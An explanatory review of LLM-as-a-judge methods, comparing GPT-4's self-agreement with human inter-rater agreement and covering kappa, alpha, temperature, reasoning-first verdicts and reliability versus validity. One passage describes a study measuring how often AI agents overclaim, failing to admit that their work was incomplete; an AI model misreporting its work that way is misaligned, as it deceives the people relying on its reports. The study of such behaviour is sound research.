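# GPT-4 as a Stand-in for Human Raters: Self-Agreement, Determinism and Validity

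## Using GPT-4 in place of human raters, and how agreement is measured

A judge model is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread quickly in 2023 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of the practice across languages, describes it as the dominant way to evaluate many kinds of machine-written text, though mostly in English.

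Judge models are cheap and fast, and they often repeat their own verdicts more consistently than people agree with one another. Whether this consistency suggests that the verdicts are right depends on which kind of "agreement" was measured, since the term covers several quite different measures.

### What human raters did, and why GPT-4 took over

Most generated text has no single right answer to check it against. For translations and summaries, researchers long relied on formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. These formulas run almost instantly but do badly on open-ended work such as stories, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). The alternative was to pay people to rate the output.

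In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested whether language models could replace human raters. They hired three certified English teachers through a freelancing platform to rate 400 short stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four questions: how grammatical it was, how well its sentences fitted together, how enjoyable it was and how relevant it was to the writing prompt. Chiang and Lee then gave several language models the same instructions, stories and questions. One teacher's ratings of 200 stories cost US$140, while the best model they could query automatically cost less than US$5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, compared with a few hours for the model.

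Chiang and Lee submitted their paper in January 2023, so GPT-4 was not among their models, but it soon became the usual choice for replacing human raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 and other models in place of crowdworkers to make pairwise choices. This cost US$6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. Besides saving money and time, a model doesn't tire or misread the guidelines, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). By then, researchers in medicine, psychology and social science were using model annotations too.

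It is hard to rehire the same human raters, and those who return have already seen the task. The English teachers also told Chiang and Lee that they needed time to settle into a consistent standard. Despite these problems, Chiang and Lee recommended using judge models for quick checks during development and having people rate a system before its release.

### What a judge prompt contains

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published prompts for the two main formats. In pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Their prompt for this format first instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The model must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard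 the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must write a short comparison, then give its verdict as A, B or, for a tie, C, in a fixed format that a script can extract. The user's question and the two answers follow these instructions.

In direct scoring, the rater sees a single answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The prompt is otherwise much the same. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding a reference answer for mathematics and other questions with a definite solution.

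In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. This format is also subject to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second. To counter this bias, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Direct scoring avoids the growth in pairs, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

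The rating format affects measured agreement because raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. Gu and colleagues list scoring scales from 1–3 up to 0–100, and pairwise prompts that forbid ties, allow them, or split them into "both good" and "both bad".

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 as judges. In March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, from GPT-4o of 2024 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with cheap models as small as 8 billion parameters. By November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) had compared GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict and write no text. Picking the best of sixteen answers cost about half a cent per prompt using one of these, Jev, including a reference answer from GPT-5.6, and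 about eight cents using GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched on.

Companies also use judge models to monitor live products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 model-based evaluators that monitor a school AI product used by millions of teachers. Companies sometimes replace their judge models. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, its rankings stayed largely the same but scores rose slightly, which the firm attributed to better grading.

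### Three kinds of agreement

Self-agreement is how often one rater, human or model, gives the same verdict when judging the same item again. It is also called intra-rater reliability or test-retest reliability. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same verdict on the same item. Human-model agreement is how often a judge model's verdict matches the verdict of a human or of a human majority.

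These are easy to confuse, and the confusion started early. Chiang and Lee sampled three answers from a model for each story, "as an analogy to three different evaluators", and computed the same statistic for the three samples as for the three teachers. The table gives their results on the 200 human-written stories for text-davinci-003, a forerunner of GPT-4. The first two columns of figures use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column uses Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the stories, so it is on a different scale.

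| Question | Teachers with each other (alpha) | Model with itself (alpha) | Model with teachers' average (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Likability | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

On relevance, 0.71 against 0.05 looks like a triumph for the model. But the 0.71 comes from one rater answering three times. Its proper counterpart is how well a single teacher would agree with herself, and each teacher rated each story only once. That gap is typical: Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found no self-agreement data for the human raters in existing benchmarks. (The grammaticality row is a reminder that models don't always come out steadier, even in this lopsided comparison.)

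Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt matched human choices about as often as humans matched each other, but lacked their variability. They wanted to imitate human raters, inconsistencies included, so they simulated variation between people and within one person separately. They built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts to mimic differences between people, and flipped 25% of the verdicts at random to mimic one person's inconsistency.

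Human-model agreement also depends on which humans do the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with those of two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with three experts and at 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable. Measured agreement depends on the rule for counting a match, too. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

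### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that come from luck, and two raters who chose between two verdicts by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

Chance-corrected measures take the luck out. The best known for two raters sorting items into categories is Cohen's kappa:

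κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items. If they both use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If they both use one label 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82%, and kappa falls to 0.17. If chance agreement were 90%, the formula would give (0.85 − 0.90) / 0.10 = −0.50.

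That last case shows the direction of the effect, but two real raters couldn't quite produce it, because if both use one label about 95% of the time, they can disagree on at most about a tenth of the items. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a possible example in which both raters use one label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

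On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with human votes, Norman and colleagues found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge they tested. They equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. Their percentage excludes items that the humans called a tie, while they describe kappa as calculated from three labels (A, B or tie). If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and humans with ties included. Excluding ties therefore seems to account for roughly half of the gap.

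Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, works with missing ratings, and can count small disagreements less than large ones. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between raters and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random. On a 1-to-5 scale, a researcher can square the difference between two scores, so that a pair of scores of 4 and 5 adds 1 to the disagreement and a pair of 1 and 5 adds 16.

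Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. Text-curie-001, one of the weaker models that Chiang and Lee tried, gave the same cohesiveness score in all three samples for 47.5% of the human-written stories. The three teachers all gave the same score for 27%. Yet the model's alpha was 0.01 and the teachers' was 0.32, because the model's scores barely varied from story to story and so would often match by chance.

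Another measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. It can be calculated for a single rating or for the average of several, and the second figure can be much higher. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the average of four raters reaches 0.8. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had a modest correlation of 0.49 to 0.55, while the averaged ratings were acceptable. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the measure separately to the human panel, to a panel of judge models, and to the match between human and model averages, which avoids the confusion in the table above.

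Many studies report ordinary correlation, which is a less strict measure of agreement because a constant difference between raters doesn't lower it. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points higher than the humans do correlates perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

Agreement between a model and human raters is easier to interpret alongside the human raters' agreement with one another on the same items. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the combined labels of five experts at a kappa of 0.82 on 892 yes-or-no style rubric checks, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.87.

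### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how stable a measurement is when someone repeats it, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Repeated weighings would all be off by the same amount, so finding the error requires a second scale that you have reason to trust.

Judge models are usually checked against a panel of people, whose scores may be a poor standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers a small set of European Court of Human Rights cases, three judge models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness at an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Each judge model correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own and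 that "reliability is not validity". The principle is right, but the human average is an unreliable standard when the annotators agree so little on the scores, and even an excellent judge might correlate with it only modestly.

Agreement with human raters is a fairly direct test of validity when the judge is meant to predict which answer people will like. It is a less direct test when the judge is meant to find the correct answer, because people can be wrong too, and a judge can agree with them by making the same mistakes.

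### Three meanings of "judging its own outputs"

The phrase "a model judging its own outputs" can refer to three things. In one, a researcher sends the same judge prompt again, with no record of the earlier reply, and checks whether the model gives the same verdict. This measures self-agreement, regardless of who wrote the text being judged.

GPT-4 may also grade text that it wrote itself, for example when it compares its own answer with a rival model's. This raises the concern of self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. Researchers can test for self-preference with a single verdict per item, and a judge with perfect self-agreement could still show it.

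The phrase can also mean asking the model to confirm or revise a verdict it gave earlier. Gu and colleagues describe similar feedback loops, in which a yes-or-no check such as "Modification needed" decides whether the model makes another attempt. Because the new prompt includes the earlier verdict, the later one is not an independent repeat, and a match between them is weak evidence of self-agreement.

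## Why repeated answers from one model agree more than answers from different people

Chiang and Lee compared three samples from one model with the ratings of three teachers, and the samples agreed with one another far more on relevance than the teachers did. This can happen even if the model rates stories no better than a teacher does. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, explains why by treating every score as a sum of parts.

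### Quality, reading and noise

Part of a score reflects quality that all raters would recognise in the text. Part of it reflects how this rater reads this text: one teacher forgives a weak ending that another can't stand, and she will forgive it again next month. The rest is momentary noise, such as tiredness in a person or random sampling in a model. The score that rater i gives text j on occasion t is then

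X_ijt = q_j + r_ij + e_ijt

where q is the shared quality, r is the rater's own reading and e is the noise.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, develop a fuller version for human labelling, with extra terms for an item's difficulty and an annotator's general tendencies. They fitted part of it to data from four annotators, who judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and reviewed the labels two months later. The tendency to depart from the consensus label varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between trials (0.22).

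If the parts are independent, their variances add. Suppose quality has a variance of 1.0, idiosyncratic reading 0.6 and noise 0.4, so a person's scores have a total variance of 2.0. Suppose also that a model's scores have the same reading variance as a person's but no noise, for a total of 1.6. The correlation between two sets of scores is the variance they share, divided by the square root of the product of their total variances.

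| Scores compared | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person, rating twice | Quality and reading | 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80 |
| Two people | Quality | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |
| The model, rating twice | Quality and reading | 1.6 / 1.6 = 1.00 |
| The model and one person | Quality | 1.0 / √(1.6 × 2.0) ≈ 0.56 |

The fair comparison for the model's 1.00 is the 0.80 for one person's repeated answers, and that difference shows only that the model is less noisy than a person. Comparing the 1.00 with the 0.50 for two people would repeat the mismatch in Chiang and Lee's comparison.

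In the last row, the model matches a person better than a second person would, although its reading is no closer to the shared quality than anyone else's. It agrees more only because its scores lack the noise in a person's scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a case that fits this pattern. On one set of long narrative essays, the best judge model correlated at 0.69 with a trained rater, while a second trained rater correlated at 0.62 with the first. The judge may read essays better than the second rater, or it may just be more consistent. These two correlations can't show which, because that would take repeat scores from the same people.

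Two models can also agree with each other more than either agrees with a person. If half of the reading variance is common to both models, perhaps because they trained on similar text, two noiseless models correlate at (1.0 + 0.3) / 1.6 = 0.81, while each correlates with a person at only 0.56.

The gap between the model and people also widens when a researcher picks texts of similar quality. If the quality variance falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and the raters stay the same, agreement between two people drops from 0.50 to 0.20 and one person's self-agreement drops from 0.80 to 0.68, while the noiseless model's self-agreement stays at 1.00.

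Sunkavalli estimated a similar split for real judge models. Twelve of them scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between essays and between essay prompts accounted for 60% of the variance in scores, differences in how individual judges scored particular essays and prompts for 15%, and noise between repeats for 8%. The remaining 17% came from severity, a judge's tendency to mark everything high or low. The formula above leaves severity out because it doesn't affect correlation. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.91 between one judge's repeat scores and about 0.72 between two different judges' scores.

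The 60% is whatever the twelve models respond to in common, which is not necessarily essay quality and may include shared mistakes. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56.

### How temperature changes self-agreement

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a number z, called a logit, for every candidate token and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula:

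p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a name taken from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. High temperatures even out the probabilities, and low temperatures concentrate them on the most likely option (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). Neural networks normally use a temperature of 1, according to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so software takes the most probable token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

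Suppose a judge replies with a single token, A or B, and chooses A with probability p. The softmax formula then reduces to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (z_A − z_B) / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A, so temperature divides the log-odds by T, and halving the temperature doubles them. Two separate calls agree if both return A or both return B, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.7 at a temperature of 1, the log-odds are 0.85 and self-agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the log-odds to 1.21, p to 0.77 and self-agreement to 0.65. The table also includes a judge with a weaker preference and one with a stronger preference.

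| Temperature | p = 0.6 at T = 1 | p = 0.7 at T = 1 | p = 0.9 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At temperature zero, a judge that barely prefers A looks exactly as decided as one that strongly prefers it. (In practice, tiny numerical differences between runs can still tip a near-tie.)

Suppose a judge choosing between two verdicts favours one with probability 0.7 on every item at a temperature of 1, and its favourite is correct on 80% of items. At a temperature of zero, it has the same favourite but always chooses it, so its accuracy rises from 62% to 80%. If its favourite were correct on only 40% of items, accuracy would fall from 46% to 40%. In both cases, self-agreement rises from 0.58 to 1. A low temperature is therefore sensible for a good judge, but the resulting self-agreement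 can't show that the judge is good.

Measurements are consistent with this explanation. In Sunkavalli's audit, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat scores, depending on the judge, while each judge's average score moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tested two models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that their agreement with people hardly changed. This may be because noise lowers that agreement only slightly. In the variance example, removing all of a rater's noise raises its correlation with a person only from 0.50 to 0.56.

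### When the judge writes its reasoning first

The temperature formula assumed that the verdict was the whole reply. But the pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues published asks for a short comparison before the verdict, and many newer models reason at length. The probability of a verdict v is then a sum over every piece of reasoning r that the model might write on the way:

P(v) = Σ_r P(r) × P(v | r)

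*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) treats reasoning as a path that matters only for the answer it leads to. When a model reasons before answering, temperature acts on every token of that path. An early word can change the rest of the comparison, so there is no single log-odds figure to divide by the temperature, T.

When a model reasons before giving a verdict, the reasoning usually determines the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) recorded the probability of the verdict word in 279 fact-checking judgments for which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote its reasoning first. The median probability was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. At these probabilities, sampling the verdict word would almost never change the outcome, so nearly all variation between calls has to come from the reasoning.

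A near-certain verdict word is therefore poor evidence that a case is clear-cut. In 57 of the judgments, the model picked a side where the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and that label never appeared among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu asked other judge models that had made this mistake a separate question about the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra then identified material evidence on both sides in 29 of its 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45.

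Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of verdict probabilities. They asked GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 9 and rescaled the scores from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the average standard deviation was 0.103 when the model scored directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. When it chose the better of two answers, the figures were 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Each figure with reasoning measures the spread after one explanation, so the spread over all possible explanations could be much wider.

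Greedy decoding gives a steadier verdict partly by discarding the spread of possible scores, which contains useful information. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers directly, the weighted average raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. One reason is that the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average was right 72% of the time.

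Reasoning before the verdict also means that greedy decoding may not return the model's most common verdict. Suppose a judge can open its comparison in three ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to verdict A. The other two each have a probability of 0.3 and always lead to B. At a temperature of 1, the judge returns B 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening and so always returns A.

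In this example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of B verdicts from 60% to 53% and self-agreement from 0.52 to 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, self-agreement rises to 1, but the judge's preference switches to the opposite verdict. So self-agreement doesn't have to rise steadily as the temperature falls.

Wang, Wei and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in 2022, though in solving problems rather than judging texts. Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems right with greedy decoding and 74.4% right by a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions. The greedy answer must therefore have differed from the majority answer on at least 17.9% of the problems. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the same objection to greedy decoding, which follows only one of many plausible paths.

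With a strong recent judge and a well-defined task, a single call can match the majority verdict much more often. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had admitted that their work was incomplete, collecting eight verdicts on each of 774 runs. All eight agreed on 91% of runs, and a single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. On the other 69 runs, the most common verdict got about three-quarters of the votes on average, much like the judge with p = 0.7 above. Those disagreements were concentrated on whether overclaiming was explicit or merely misleading, the distinction that mattered most to the study's conclusions. Even so, the study's main rates moved by less than a percentage point.

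### What repetition can't fix

Averaging n calls to one model divides the variance of the noise by n but doesn't change the model's own reading, which is the same in every call. Averaging n different people reduces the variance from both noise and individual readings, as long as those readings are independent. Using the variances from the earlier example and assuming the model is as noisy as a person, the averages correlate with the shared quality as follows.

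| Number of scores averaged | One rater, asked repeatedly | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Two people already do better than one rater asked any number of times.

Averaging repeated calls also doesn't remove a judge's overall harshness or leniency. The harshest judge in Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored essays an average of 189 points below the human scores on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Its root-mean-square error was 243 points after averaging three calls. If its noise was typical of the twelve judges, that error would have been about 246 points with a single call and about 242 with infinitely many.

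Human scores helped more. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove each judge's average bias, which reduced the typical error across all the judges from 191 points to 160. Much of the error remained because judges and people disagreed about particular essays as well as about how strictly to score overall.

Some studies treat repeated calls as if they were separate raters, which makes their results look more certain than they are. The standard correction gives the number of independent ratings that N correlated ones are worth:

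N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two calls on the same item. In the running example, error consists of reading (0.6) and noise (0.4), and only the reading carries over between calls, so ρ is 0.6. Ten calls are then equivalent to 1.6 independent ratings, and the limit, however many calls are made, is 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ for seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. One of the three prompt versions omitted the reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent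 ratings. Across all the data, a researcher who counted ten calls as ten raters would typically report a standard error 2.7 times too small.

Two of Zhang and Martinez's judges show that this consistency has little to do with accuracy. With the benchmark's own prompt, Gemma 3 1B had a ρ of 0.885 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.878. Their reported error rates imply that the smaller model was right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the larger one about 95%.

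Repeated agreement can also bias formal statistical estimates. One common statistical model estimates a judge's error rates without human labels, assuming that repeated calls err independently. When most items get ten identical verdicts, its estimated error rates are therefore low. Zhang and Martinez tested it on 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and it underestimated the total error rate in every one. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. A version that allowed for correlation did much better, but it still performed poorly when a judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

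Asking different models helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, using 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

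Repetition is still worthwhile if noise is the problem, because it shows which items are close calls and makes a score easier to reproduce. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran 50 trials per question, found diminishing returns beyond about 20.

### Reliability as a ceiling on validity

Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from the "true score", meaning the average that a rater would settle on over endless repeats. Noise weakens any correlation between two sets of scores. If R is the reliability of each set, the observed correlation between a judge and some criterion, such as a human's scores, is

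r_observed = r_true × √(R_judge × R_criterion)

where r_true is the correlation between their true scores. Since r_true can't be more than 1, the observed correlation can't exceed √(R_judge × R_criterion). This limit is called the attenuation bound. A judge with a reliability of 0.49 can't correlate above 0.70 with even a perfect criterion, which is a good reason to want reliable judges.

The actual correlation can be lower than this bound. In the running example, the model has a reliability of 1 and the person 0.80, so their scores could correlate at up to √0.80 = 0.89. They correlate at 0.56 because their readings differ and their true scores correlate at only 0.625. With perfect self-agreement, random error in the model's scores no longer lowers validity, but the difference in readings still does.

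The same formula shows how much noise in human scores can lower a good judge's correlation with them. If the aim is to measure shared quality, each person's private reading also counts as error, and the reliability of one person's score in the example drops to 0.50. A judge that measured shared quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.71 with one person's scores and at 0.91 with the average of five people's scores.

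The formula can also be used to estimate how much the weak human standard limits correlations in the European Court of Human Rights cases described earlier. If the annotators' alpha of 0.09 is a fair estimate of one annotator's reliability, the average of the three has a reliability of about 0.23, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at no more than about 0.48. The judge models' 0.16 to 0.33 looks less bad compared with that limit than with 1. Sunkavalli likewise warns that unreliable human scores lower the correlations for the Brazilian essays.

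These ceilings assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the human raters' errors. If the judge and the raters both reward long answers regardless of quality, their agreement can exceed the ceiling without either measuring quality any better.

### Where classical test theory misleads about judge models

Researchers have begun to report exam statistics for judge models, especially those that need no correct labels and only one round of scoring. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of these statistics. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might or might not contain, and so knew the correct verdict on every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong.

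One of the statistics, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures internal consistency. It is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A flawless judge would therefore have scored almost the same, because the coefficient mostly reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability.

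In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% barely changed the coefficient if the answers also became more varied. If the judge had made its mistakes independently, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47, so the clustering of its errors made the judge look more consistent.

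The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index is the average squared distance of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for their observed scores. It runs from 0 to 1, so readers can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but only that a pass or fail on these ten claims would match the result on the much larger pool of claims they are supposedly drawn from. The table compares both with the judge's actual accuracy.

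| Claims needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability: judge | Dependability: correct verdicts | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Both statistics understate how often the judge was right on this material. Correct verdicts have an accuracy of 1 by definition, but neither statistic exceeds 0.85 for them.

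With only one judge and one prompt, an analysis has no separate variance term for the judge. The judge's tendencies are the same in every verdict, so they are mixed into the apparent differences between answers and between checklist items, and no later calculation can separate them. Zhu criticises an earlier analysis for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model couldn't serve as a judge, because that figure also depended on how varied the samples were.

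Repeating the same prompt wouldn't solve this, because it measures only sampling noise. Zhu recommends either comparing verdicts with correct labels or rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much the scores change. Here, comparison with correct labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, an imbalance that none of the three statistics could show. The exact figures come from one model and artificial answers to 13 questions, after two others were dropped because the judge's output was unusable, but the argument about the missing variance term doesn't depend on them.

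## Experiments that ask a model to judge the same text again

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, researchers began asking it to judge the same texts repeatedly, and two early results seem to contradict each other.

### Two early results for GPT-4

Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, had GPT-4 grade answers to university macroeconomics questions from April to July 2023. Experts wrote 108 answers, ranging from very good to nonsense, to eight questions. The prompt, in German, gave GPT-4 the role of a professor and supplied a model solution, described as worth five stars for both content and style. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 wrote brief feedback on the content and style of each answer, then rated each quality from one to five stars.

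In *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, ten rounds of ratings between April and June had an intraclass correlation of 0.999 for both content and style. This figure is for the average of all ten ratings. The paper's F statistics, which compare the variation between answers with the leftover noise, imply about 0.99 for a single rating, which is still almost perfect. The journal version adds that the ratings for many answers didn't vary.

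An eleventh round in July agreed less well with the average of the first ten. Agreement was 0.944, or about 0.89 without the boost from averaging. Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain the drop, because the earlier rounds had so little of it. Hackl and colleagues took it as a sign that GPT-4's behaviour had changed over time. That is plausible because the provider can update the model, but a single round is weak evidence.

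GPT-4 looked much less consistent when scoring news summaries. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) used SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries with expert scores for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Agreement among GPT-4's repeated scores had an alpha of 0.587, compared with 0.659 among the human experts.

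This again compares one rater's self-agreement with agreement among different people, which should have favoured the model. But GPT-4 still agreed with itself less than the experts agreed with each other.

The experts had the advantage of a second round of scoring, though. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that SummEval's experts agreed at a kappa of only 0.41 in the first round and reached 0.71 in the second. GPT-4 would probably have looked steadier than the experts did in their first round.

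### What could produce opposite results

The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. Hackl and colleagues designed their answers to cover every level of quality, and some would be easy to score consistently, including strings of symbols, copies of the question, and copies of the model solution, for which the prompt specified five stars. SummEval's machine-written summaries are all real attempts at the same task, so they probably differ less in quality, and the same amount of noise would then lower self-agreement more.

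The prompts also differed in that GPT-4 could compare each economics answer with a model solution, but for the summaries it had only the article and a description of the quality to score. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) found a large gap in reliability between two tasks that differed in a similar way. When three small judge models marked answers right or wrong against a supplied correct answer, their reliability over repeated runs was about 0.99. When the same models picked the best of five answers without a reference, it was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures above zero. The second task also had five options instead of two, so the reference answer may explain only part of the gap.

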